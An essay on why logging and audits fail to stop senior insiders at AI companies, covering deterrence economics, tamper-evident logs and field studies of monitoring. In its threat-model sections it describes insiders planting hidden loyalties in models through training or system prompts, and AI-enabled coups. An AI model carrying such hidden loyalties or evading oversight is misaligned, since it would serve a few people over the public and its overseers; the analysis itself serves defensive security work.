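# Logging without prevention: why after-the-fact auditing fails against determined senior insiders

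## Detective controls, preventive controls and senior insiders

Auditors distinguish detective controls, which record or reveal an act, from preventive controls, which make an act impossible or block it until a condition is met. A camera over a bank vault's door is a detective control because it records everyone who enters but stops nobody. Access logs and audits are also detective controls. A vault door that opens only when two people turn two different keys is a preventive control because it stops anyone who comes alone, even when nobody is watching.

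Organisations aim both kinds of control at insiders, people with legitimate access to their premises, systems or secrets. Most insiders are clerks, engineers or analysts. A few are senior insiders, who can direct, appoint or dismiss the people who operate the controls, or change the rules those people apply. A bank president may never touch a vault key, but both key holders and the guard who watches the camera footage work for the president. Banks and governments with secrets to protect have long had to consider which controls still work against such a person, and companies that build advanced AI have more recently had to do the same.

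### Why most systems mix the two

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes preventive controls, which work before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which work after it. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) notes that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly someone corrects the problem. A bank that spots a false transfer the same afternoon may get the money back, but if it takes a year to notice, it will probably have only a record of the loss.

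The same technique can be preventive or detective. GAO lists data matching, which compares a claimant's details with another database, as both, because a match before payment can block the payment, while a match afterwards can only find the error. GAO also groups cameras with fences and alarms as measures to "prevent or deter" intruders, since a person who knows about the camera may stay away. But a camera is still a detective control, because it can't block someone who comes anyway.

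GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they generally make the best use of money, and to add detective ones where a risk calls for both. Where no suitable preventive control is possible, which GAO expects to be rare, it tells managers to strengthen and speed up the detective ones. Combining the two also has practical advantages. Nobody can require a second signature for every file a programmer opens, and when a preventive control fails or is set up wrongly, only a record will show it.

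Even a single bank branch mixes preventive and detective controls. *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, includes joint custody of the vault, dollar limits on tellers' drawers and surprise cash counts among satisfactory cash controls. The drawer limits cap how much a teller could take, and the surprise counts are a way to detect theft afterwards.

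Dividing work between people can both prevent and detect abuse. Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that nobody both carries out a transaction and checks it. *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), an older FDIC manual for examiners, explains that each person's work serves as proof of the other's accuracy, and that ideally no one person dominates any transaction. Multi-party authorization is a stricter, system-enforced rule that two or more people must approve an action. The number who must approve is called the quorum and is written k of n, where n is the number of people authorized to approve. A vault door that needs two people to open it might be 2 of 2, while a company might prefer 2 of 5 so that work can continue when one person is away.

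Computing has its own detective and preventive controls. A tamper-evident log is a detective control that lets a reader see whether the record was later deleted or altered. Egress limits and confidential computing are preventive. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, and confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware that the machine's own operator cannot read.

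### Model weights, and why nobody can take back a copy

An AI company's most valuable asset is a set of very large files containing the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) examines how to protect these files from theft. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's knowledge or consent, given enough hardware.

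Companies that keep their weights secret let customers use a model without giving them the files. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's policy from October 2023, under which the company did not distribute such weights outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Third parties got access through an API, an interface that takes in requests and sends back answers. The company can close an API customer's account, but it has no similar way to stop someone from using a copied file.

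Stealing model weights also leaves the original in place and working, so the company may not notice the theft. Once a copy is on a machine outside the company's control, the thief can easily make more, and nobody else can know how many exist. The company cannot disable these copies the way it can cancel a password or a bank can freeze an account. A court can order the thief to delete them but will struggle to verify that none remain. Newer models may overtake the stolen one, which reduces the damage over time.

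This matters for the choice of control because of GAO's point about correction. A log of the copying may identify the thief and support a prosecution, but it cannot help make the information secret again, whereas an alert about a false bank transfer sometimes leads to the money being recovered.

### Three things an insider might do

Security specialists disagree about who counts as an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word only for someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's National Protective Security Authority used a similar definition until 2023, when it switched to one that covers anyone with present or past authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Martin and Mercer object that this makes literally everyone an insider. The broad definition is still more useful for judging controls, because a control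 has to work before anyone knows who will betray trust.

Besides stealing a model's weights, the best-known danger at an AI company, an insider might secretly alter a model so that it serves them while appearing to serve everyone. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) mention an employee who tampers with training so that the loyalty persists from one generation of models to the next. A cruder method requires no training. An employee who can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's request, could add an instruction to put that employee's interests first. As a loosely related example, Stix and colleagues cite reports, seemingly confirmed by an xAI engineer, that the system prompt of the company's Grok 3 model at one point included an instruction to disregard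 sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The episode shows how little text it can take to change a model's behaviour, though it is not evidence that a leader ordered such a change.

A company that discovers an alteration in time can withdraw the model and restore or retrain a clean one, so alteration is easier to reverse than theft.

Insiders could also make private use of a model that the company has not released. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did, and a long gap of this kind gives insiders a capability that nobody outside can match or examine. Internal versions may also lack the safeguards of the public product. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Private use is harder for a detective control to identify than theft is, because the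 log may show an authorised person sending requests to a system they are entitled to use. The misuse lies in the person's purpose, which the log may not record.

### Access and authority

Access is what a person's account, badge or key lets them do, and authority is what they can order, change or excuse. Junior staff often have a good deal of access and almost no authority, while people near the top of an organisation tend to have more authority than access.

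If an engineer who maintains the servers that hold a model's weights starts to copy the files, the log records it under the engineer's name. If the company requires multi-party authorization, the copy does not go ahead until a colleague approves it. Security staff can question the engineer afterwards and close the account. The company's chief executive may have no account on those servers, so a reviewer would find no permissions to remove. But the chief executive can still tell the engineer to make the copy and the colleague to approve it, and the log will then show two employees who followed the procedure. Without access to the servers, the chief executive may also be able to change the list of approvers, or to accept an explanation and close the inquiry.

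Override is the use of rank to have a control skipped, relaxed or ignored. GAO recommends segregation of duties to address this risk, but warns that managers "cannot absolutely prevent it" because two or more employees may collude. A senior insider may not even need collusion, because a subordinate may carry out a chief executive's fraudulent instruction while reasonably believing it is lawful.

Senior managers also run much of the control system. Under GAO's standards, management designs the controls, reviews who holds which permissions, receives the automatic alerts from security logs and decides what to correct. This is a sensible way to supervise staff, but when the suspect is a manager, it can leave the suspect in charge of the response. The 2004 FDIC manual calls for the board of directors, or one of its committees, to review officers' actions periodically. This gives the checking to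 someone other than the officers, but a periodic review is still a detective control and happens after the act.

Martin and Mercer count authority over others among the things that make insiders dangerous, together with trust, legitimate access and knowledge of the security regime. Unlike access, authority works only if other people obey. An engineer with the right permissions can act alone, but a chief executive without them needs somebody to agree, and that person can refuse, ask for the order in writing, or talk about it later.

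### Do company leaders belong in the threat model?

A threat model is a defender's account of who might attack and how. Some researchers include the leaders of AI companies in theirs, largely because they expect that a leader who can give the work of an attack to AI will need fewer people to agree to it.

Stix and colleagues exclude rogue employees from the scope of their report, but one of their scenarios concerns an executive who, with a handful of trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. A company could have a legitimate reason to restrict access to so few people, such as fear of leaks to competitors. Stix and colleagues allow for cases in which the chief executive and other top officers can use a model but the board cannot, or in which only the chief executive can. In the scenario, the group starts to use the system for its own ends, either deliberately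 or by drifting gradually from harmless use. Corporate abuse has usually left a paper trail and required human intermediaries, who might have refused or testified. Here the AI system does their work instead. The company's servers could still log every request to the model, which would be a better record than most paper trails, but only if someone outside the group can read the log and act on it.

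In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to the seizure of state power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but a small group with sufficiently capable AI might manage without them. Stix and colleagues draw on this work for possible routes to a coup, including military AI systems with hidden loyalties and a decisive lead in cyber operations. The argument holds only if the systems outperform the best human experts at tasks such as persuasion and military command, a few people control them, and no outsider learns of this in time to respond.

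Critics can fairly call this speculative. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little public information about how companies use AI internally, and they offer the executive as an illustration. There are also good reasons to give leaders wide powers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, a bank's board should delegate daily business to officers and employees, though it remains responsible for the consequences of unsound policies. Somebody has to be able to replace a poor head of security or overrule an approver who is holding up urgent work. A chief executive who must decide whether to release a model has good reason to try it first.

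The objection that these threats are speculative applies mostly to a coup, and much less to ordinary misconduct. A leader could use an unreleased model to gain an edge in a private business dispute, or order a copy of the weights for a favoured partner, without superhuman AI or a grand plan. Including leaders in the threat model does not accuse any of them, just as banks put two locks on a vault without evidence that their managers are dishonest. AI companies' security frameworks do not treat all insiders alike (Anthropic's sorts them into classes), so it is necessary to check each framework to see whether a given control covers the chief executive.

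The argument from lawful powers is harder to answer, because preventive controls can also block legitimate actions. Running a company requires broad discretion over budgets, staff and products, though it is not obvious that it ever requires the power to move the weights alone. But a rule that denies the chief executive that power will also apply when an intruder is in the network, the files need moving at once, and the other key holder cannot be reached.

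## How a log is supposed to stop someone

A log lets files move at once and leaves the questions for later, which helps in an emergency but also lets a theft go ahead. It can therefore stop a person only indirectly, either because the person expects a penalty and decides against the act or because somebody reads the entry in time to step in.

### Six links between an act and a penalty

If an engineer at an AI company copies a file of model weights without permission, six things have to happen for the log to lead to a penalty. A system has to record the copying, and the record has to survive until someone looks at it. Someone has to notice the entry among thousands of harmless ones and trace it to a person. Someone then has to report the matter upward, and a person with the power to act has to do so. An engineer can interfere with perhaps one or two of these steps, usually through technical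 skill, while a senior insider can weaken all six, mostly through decisions that look like ordinary management.

Managers decide which systems keep logs and in how much detail. A chief executive can exempt a confidential project from logging for reasons that sound sensible, such as fear of leaks. Senior people also do much of their work outside logged systems, since spoken instructions leave no entry.

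Whether a log survives depends partly on policy. Storage costs money, so organisations delete old logs on a schedule that somebody senior approves. The administrators who could delete a log early also report, indirectly, to the chief executive.

Noticing suspicious activity in a log takes staff and attention. A senior insider influences the size of the review team, what it looks for and which alerts it is allowed to ignore. Even without interference, a reviewer who sees that the chief executive approved a project has good reason to treat odd activity on it as legitimate.

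Tracing an action can stop at the wrong person, because the log records the engineer who typed the command and not the executive who asked for it. Unless the engineer kept a written copy of the request, investigators may have only the engineer's word against the executive's.

An analyst normally reports suspicious activity to a manager, whose own manager may be the suspect. The analyst can go to the board or a regulator instead, but risks their career on evidence that may turn out to have an innocent explanation.

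The insider's rank probably matters most to whether anyone acts on the log. A chief executive can dismiss an engineer, but usually only the board can dismiss a chief executive. Directors get much of their information from the person they would have to judge, and may fear that a public dismissal will hurt the company more than the copying did. The chief executive may also have the authority to approve the copying retroactively, which leaves no breach to punish.

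Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links holds nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so an insider escapes nearly half the time. Now suppose that the insider's rank cuts the chance of anyone acting to 0.2 and changes nothing else. The chance that all six hold falls to about 0.12. Better cameras and search tools can't raise it above 0.2, even if they make the other five links perfect.

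These figures probably overstate the log's effectiveness in one respect, because a weak last step tends to weaken the earlier ones. Analysts are less likely to write a report if they expect nothing to come of it. On the other hand, organisations usually have more than one route to discovery, and a colleague or customer may spot what the log reviewer missed. Two independent routes, each with a 0.12 chance of catching the act, would together catch it about 22% of the time. But the routes are not independent if reports from both go to the same chief executive.

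### When the threat of a penalty deters

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In an essay from 1968, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the offender's income from the offence (including any satisfaction), p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money and U the value the person places on each level of income. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf. If G is what the offence gains the person over the best honest alternative, and F is the penalty, the penalty deters only if

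pF > G.

If each of the six links has a 0.9 probability of holding, the penalty has to be nearly twice the gain to deter someone. That rises to more than eight times the gain if the last link's probability is only 0.2.

The formula assumes that offenders keep the gain even when they are caught, which is roughly true for a copied secret. When a bank catches a false transfer and recovers the money, the offender loses the gain, and the condition becomes pF > (1 − p)G. At a probability of 0.53, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain is then enough. The same log therefore deters theft of recoverable money better than theft of secrets, which takes a penalty about twice as large to deter.

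Deterrence depends on how likely the insider thinks they are to face consequences, so a log they don't know about can't deter them. Field studies can test how employees respond to monitoring, but the results may not apply to senior insiders, who often know better than anyone how seldom a report leads to action.

In Becker's model, raising the certainty of punishment (p) deters an offender more than raising its severity (f) by the same percentage only if the offender likes risk. Judges and others with experience of the courts commonly report that certainty matters more, which in the model implies that offenders like risk. If senior insiders also like risk, their rank lowers p, the factor they respond to most, and harsher penalties are a poor substitute.

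Becker's model also provides a strong argument for logging. Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, society could raise p, the probability of conviction, close to 1, set punishments above the gain from the offence, and cut offences "almost at will". But raising p is expensive because it takes more police and court time. Logging makes part of that work very cheap, since a computer can record every access to a file for next to nothing. For an ordinary employee, whose managers have every reason to act, the remaining steps between the record and punishment may work quite well.

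Penalties after the fact can also be far cheaper than prevention. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the legal economist Shavell (2003) imagines putting a police officer in every car to prevent speeding and improper turns. This would work but cost an absurd amount, so society fines bad drivers instead. Intervening later is also attractive when the authority knows less about an act than the person who commits it. An AI company is often in this position, since it can't know in advance which of an engineer's many file accesses serves a bad purpose.

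A log also lets a company discipline someone for opening files without permission, whether or not the files ever leak. A smaller penalty can then be enough to deter them. In one of Shavell's examples, an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the penalty comes only when harm occurs, the threat works only on an offender who has at least 500 to lose, whereas 50 is enough if the penalty follows every such act.

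### The most an offender can lose

All of this assumes that the penalty can be as large as it needs to be. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows what happens when it can't. Someone with assets of $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 will treat it exactly like liability of $30,000, because that is all a court can take. If L is the most a person can lose, any penalty above L deters no better than L itself, and the condition becomes

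p × min(F, L) > G.

If G is larger than L, the threat fails even when p is 1. Certain detection and certain punishment would not deter this person.

The limit on penalties and the chance of escape also compound each other. Suppose an executive has $50 million to lose and could gain $200 million. The act would be worthwhile even if punishment were certain, and at a 0.12 probability of punishment the expected penalty is only about $6 million. Shavell (1983) models both effects in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* and concludes that if either the chance of being sued or the offender's assets are low enough, it is best to regulate conduct directly, and adding liability brings no further benefit. When the chance of escaping suit and the limit on assets weaken incentives only moderately, combining regulation and liability works best.

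Shavell's models concern accidents caused by too little care, so applying them to deliberate acts is an extension. Besides losing money, a deliberate offender can go to prison and lose a career and a reputation, all of which raise L considerably. A chief executive has more career and reputation to lose than a clerk, so if both face the same chance of punishment, the threat might deter the chief executive better when the gain is moderate. But L is finite, and some gains are very large. Becker's measure of income includes satisfaction as well as money, so a person who believes that the act serves a great cause may be impossible to deter.

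Some acts also change the chance of punishment. An executive might use a company's unreleased model to win a boardroom fight and then choose the directors who would have judged the case. The log of the model's use could be complete, but the people entitled to act on it now owe their seats to the suspect. The executive faces a penalty only if the attempt fails. If s is the chance of success, deterrence requires

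(1 − s)pF > sG,

where p is now the chance of punishment after a failure. Take p as 0.9. At even odds of success, the penalty has to be about 1.1 times the gain, but with an 80% chance of success it has to be about 4.4 times the gain. As success becomes nearly certain, the required penalty grows without limit. The seizure of state power is the extreme case, since the winner may control the prosecutors and courts as well as the company.

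### Catching an act while it is under way

A log can still help against someone whom no penalty deters, if somebody reads it quickly enough. The condition is that

detection time + response time < time the act takes.

The time available to respond runs from the first log entry that could raise suspicion until nobody can undo the damage. For a false bank transfer, that deadline may come days after the payment, when the money moves out of reach. For model weights, it comes when a complete copy leaves the company's control.

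Suppose that copying a model takes six hours. If an alert goes out after ten minutes and the security team can cut the connection within half an hour, the team would stop the copying hours before it finished. A weekly review would find the theft only after it was complete. Slower acts are easier to interrupt. Secretly altering a model through training, for example, may take weeks, which gives reviewers many chances to notice. But an insider who wants an unreleased model to answer a single question may need only a minute.

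An organization can meet the condition by slowing the act down, as an egress limit does, or by speeding up the review. Software that reads each log entry as it arrives might suspend a suspicious account within seconds. If the system also holds each request until the software has checked it, a suspicious request never goes ahead. The log and its reviewer then become a preventive control rather than a detective one, like data matching before a payment.

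The best argument for logging is that AI can review the logs. An automated reviewer can approve almost all requests without a noticeable delay, so it can cover every file access, which a second human approver cannot. A capable AI reviewer can judge each entry in context, so it doesn't need a complete list of forbidden acts in advance. It can also read every entry, while a human team would read only a sample. Anthropic, for example, plans to have AI review its internal records. As these reviewers improve, they should make detection both more likely and faster.

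At first, at least, an automatic block doesn't depend on someone reporting the matter or someone senior acting on it. This is valuable against a senior insider, whose rank can easily weaken both steps. But somebody still has to decide what the software looks for and who may release a blocked request, and false alarms create pressure to loosen the rules. If staff make 100,000 requests a day and the software wrongly stops one in a thousand, it interrupts legitimate work 100 times a day. That gives a chief executive a respectable reason to ask for a looser threshold or a list of exempt accounts. If the chief executive can grant that request alone, the block constrains everyone in the company except the chief executive. A system that only sends an alert is still a detective control, however fast it is, because a person has to respond.

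### How tamper-evident logs work

If someone can alter a log's entries, the log is of little use to a reviewer who checks it quickly or an investigator who arrives a year later. Tamper-evident logs make such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash.

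A hash chain links the entries of a log together. The system computes a hash from the first entry, then combines that hash with the second entry to compute the next hash, and so on. If D is an entry and Y the chain's value after it, then in simplified form

Y(n) = hash of [Y(n−1), D(n)].

Altering the tenth entry in a hash chain changes the tenth hash and every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log can alter the entry and recompute all of those hashes, so the chain also needs something outside that person's control.

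*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, describes how to use a secret key to make tampering with old log entries detectable. The logging machine starts with a key that it shares with a separate, trusted machine. It uses the key to authenticate an entry, hashes the key to get the next one, and permanently erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the logging machine finds only the current key and can't work backwards to the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap at the next contact.

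Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method can protect entries that the machine writes after an intruder takes it over, since the intruder then controls what it writes. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes hardware that nobody can erase, or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, it can send a copy of each entry immediately, which is often possible on a modern company network. But if the trusted machine's administrators work for the chief executive, the scheme protects the log against an intruder but not necessarily against the chief executive.

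Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat whoever runs the log as untrusted from the beginning, an assumption that fits a senior insider better. They name insiders with high-level access among the threats. Each time the log grows, its operator must sign and hand over a commitment, a hash that fixes the log's entire contents so far. Auditors collect these commitments and can later demand proof that a given entry is still there, or that today's log contains everything yesterday's did.

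A Merkle tree makes the proofs short. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The system hashes each record, hashes the four results in two pairs, and then hashes the two pair-hashes together to get a single top hash. Changing any record changes the top hash. To prove that the first record is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the second record and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The auditor computes the rest and compares the result with the top hash they already hold. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype gave a proof of 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

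An operator could still show different versions of the log to different auditors, so auditors have to compare the commitments they receive. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and stress that tampering will go undetected if nobody examines the log. An outside auditor can hold the commitments without reading the entries, which lets a company keep them confidential. Such an auditor can prove that the company changed or withheld a record, but will not notice that an intact record describes a theft, because they have not read it.

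Tamper-evident logs strengthen one of the six links, the survival of the record. They do nothing about an act that was never logged, and they preserve false entries just as they preserve true ones. How much they help depends on which link the senior insider weakens. In the earlier illustration, the insider's rank cut the chance of anyone acting to 0.2. Making survival certain raises the overall probability only from 0.12 to 0.13 in that case. If the insider had instead cut the chance of the record surviving to 0.2, with every other link at 0.9, making survival certain would raise the overall probability from 0.12 to 0.59.

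### A public log that its own operators missed

The web uses logs of this kind on a large scale. A browser confirms that a website is genuine by checking its certificate, which is issued by a company or agency called a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees, where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued.

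Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *RFC 9162*, which defines the second version of Certificate Transparency, that the logs neither prevent nor themselves detect a wrongly issued certificate. Website owners have to look for certificates they didn't request. Laurie and colleagues note that even if an owner finds one, the authority might refuse to revoke it. A log also has a set period in which to publish a new entry, and someone could use a bad certificate for up to twice that period before it becomes available for audit.

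Many browsers reject any certificate that comes without proof of logging. This makes the log a preventive control, but only against unlogged certificates. Browsers still accept a wrongly issued certificate with the proper proof until someone notices it.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how long detection can take. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, apparently as internal tests. Fina revoked some within minutes, but one remained valid for more than three months. All twelve appeared in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious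 certificates, yet it missed these. Its monitoring didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses and didn't filter well enough to handle the volume of entries, and the alerts were so noisy that Cloudflare hadn't turned them on for all its own domains.

Outsiders noticed the problem instead. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its official channel, and picked the matter up only when someone wrote to a public mailing list. Fina had revoked the last certificates within about eighteen hours of Cloudflare declaring an incident. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

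Nobody senior was trying to hide anything here, and the record was public and intact. People failed to notice the problem and to pass reports on, which cryptography can't fix. Open access to the log did help, because people outside both companies could read it and raise the alarm without anyone's permission. They could also report to someone able to act without the authority's consent. Microsoft's software trusted Fina's certificates, and some nine hours before Fina finished revoking the ones Cloudflare had identified, Microsoft had begun to block them.

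## Evidence that monitoring changes behaviour

A log may deter people who expect someone to read it, even if its operators read it badly. Four field studies measure the strength of this effect. Two followed ordinary employees, and two followed village officials and mayors who controlled public money.

### Theft reports in 392 restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied software that looks for signs of theft by servers, using data from 392 American restaurants in five chains between March 2010 and February 2012. The restaurants already recorded every order and payment. The software searched those records for patterns that honest work was unlikely to produce and sent the manager a weekly report naming the servers involved, but it did not block anything.

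The restaurants got the software at different times, and the order seems to have depended on the vendor's installation schedule rather than on how much theft each restaurant had. The researchers could therefore compare a restaurant that had just started using it with others still waiting. The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers had figures for earlier theft, which the managers had never been shown.

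In a 2013 version of the paper, Pierce and colleagues report that detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The fall grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, so it was probably more than a brief reaction to new monitoring, though some restaurants had no data for the third month. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Servers may have worked harder for tips after losing their income from theft. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from a drop in unreported theft, because the vendor had set the software to flag only blatant cases.

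Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour rather than from honest people replacing thieves. Managers fired few of the servers they caught, since training new ones is expensive, and many just told their staff about the software. The threat of a penalty worked even though managers seldom carried it out. This fits the deterrence condition, because each theft was small enough that even a slight risk of losing a job could outweigh the gain.

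A server who switched to a method of theft that the software could not detect would have looked honest, but the rise in revenue suggests that most servers did not switch.

### Call centres where cheating had no consequences

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) examined the effect of weaker monitoring at a company that raised money for charities by telephone from 16 call centres. The company paid a bonus for pledges, which tempted employees to invent them. To discourage this, it phoned back a sample of donors. At the end of each week, it told employees and their supervisors about any bad calls and deducted those calls from the employees' bonus pay. The study involved 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

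In June 1994 the company cut the share of pledges it checked from 10% to 5% at twelve of the centres. At the other four it raised the share to 25% but passed on only some of the results, and initially none at one centre. It could therefore count suspicious calls for which the employee had not been penalised. Neither the employees nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

After a week in which a centre received no reports, the ratio of suspicious calls to verified pledges rose by 0.03, which is large compared with an average of 0.02. For individual employees, each suspicious call that went unreported in the first week led to about 1.3 more the next week. Over the whole experiment the figure was about 0.5, probably because the employees most inclined to cheat had noticed early that nobody seemed to be checking.

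At the four centres, the company was checking more pledges than before and had better records of employees' cheating, but behaviour got worse because employees stopped seeing any consequences. An executive who knows that nobody will act on a log is in much the same position as a fundraiser who is never questioned about false pledges.

Many employees did not respond. At the centre that received no reports at first, 16 of the 39 employees surveyed made more suspicious calls the following week. Across the experiment, the median employee made almost no suspicious calls. Employees who thought well of the company cheated less, and getting away with a bad call affected them less. Monitoring mainly restrains a minority, whom a company can't easily identify in advance.

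Employees who expected to have trouble finding an equivalent job responded more strongly than their colleagues to getting away with a suspicious call, making about 1.3 further such calls the next week compared with 0.7. This doesn't fit the standard account of deterrence, under which they should have been more careful because they had more to lose. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some of them may have had poor impulse control, but acknowledge that this is speculation. The result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a chief executive will be easier to deter because of a larger stake in the job.

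### Audits of Indonesian village officials

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. An elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers, and could claim to have spent more than it did.

Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting, so an official caught stealing could face disgrace even without a prosecution.

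To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost in honest construction.

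In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. The estimate is not very precise. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, or about 3% when the comparison includes smaller works such as culverts. The engineers measured the works before the final round of audits, and villages that had already been through an interim audit did no better than those that had not. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any correction by the auditors.

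Almost a fifth of the money still went missing, even though every official in these villages knew that auditors would come. Olken attributes this to uncertain punishment. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. In villages where the head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from exposure, only an estimated 6% or so of the money went missing when an audit was certain.

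The officials may also have switched to giving jobs to their relatives, a form of misuse the auditors did not look for when they checked the accounts and roads. Compared with the change for other villagers, the audits made relatives of the project's head about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village government officials about 8 points more likely. These are large effects, since only 30% of all households surveyed had such work.

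Olken treats this as a sign of displacement, but not proof. Officials who expected an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. But villagers with many social connections, who might have been just as trustworthy, did not gain jobs similarly. Relatives of village officials were also more likely to get the better-paid work. If the jobs were favours, misuse fell by less than the amount of missing money did.

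Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. The project's organisers had to account for their spending at public meetings, but the village head normally decided whom to invite. Olken's team distributed hundreds of extra invitations in some villages and added anonymous comment forms in others. Attendance rose by about 40%, but on average the amount of missing money hardly changed. The comment forms did reduce it where schools alone handed them out. When the forms went through the village government, local leaders could steer them to their supporters.

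*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing money where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. If so, adding a second group of monitors can achieve less than expected.

### Audits of Brazilian mayors

In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing their use of federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each, checking accounts, construction and public services. The comptroller publishes the reports and sends them to prosecutors, the police and the courts. By February 2015, it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

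In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used audits between July 2006 and March 2013 to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The lottery had decided which municipalities were in each group, so other differences between the groups should be small.

Municipalities that had been audited before had about 8% fewer acts of corruption. Their administrative mistakes, such as badly completed documents, did not fall measurably. An audit also made a later police crackdown on corruption or conviction of a mayor about 20% more likely. Using a statistical model, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and much less to elections.

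Mayors also seem to have learned from what happened to others. Avis and colleagues found that in places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5%. They found no such effect in places without local media. This is good evidence that deterrence depends on what people believe about the risk. Avis and colleagues also found no support for the idea that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better.

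The 8% is the effect of one past audit, not of the whole programme. Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, and news from neighbours had probably deterred some municipalities in the comparison group. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment within the programme in which a temporary rise of about 20 percentage points in the risk of an audit was announced. The share of local procurement processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

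Even so, much misuse continued. In a sample of reports, Avis and colleagues estimate that officials had diverted 30% of the audited money. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied bureaucrats instead of mayors in the same municipalities. They found short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

### Why the officials could not simply override the audits

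A mayor is a senior insider within the municipality, with power over its staff and budget, but cannot dismiss a federal auditor, take the municipality out of the lottery or stop the comptroller from publishing a report. The auditors have little discretion that a mayor could exploit, because the comptroller's central office randomly selects the projects they inspect. Brazil also recruits them by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams, which makes bribery harder.

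The Indonesian auditors had a worse reputation. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* describes their agency as "often considered corrupt". Their audits still reduced missing money, so outside auditors can evidently restrain local leaders even when their own integrity is in doubt. Their scores also matched the engineers' findings well enough to suggest that officials had not simply bought the auditors off.

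### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

A recent criminal case shows what cameras can do at an AI company, though prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations described below.

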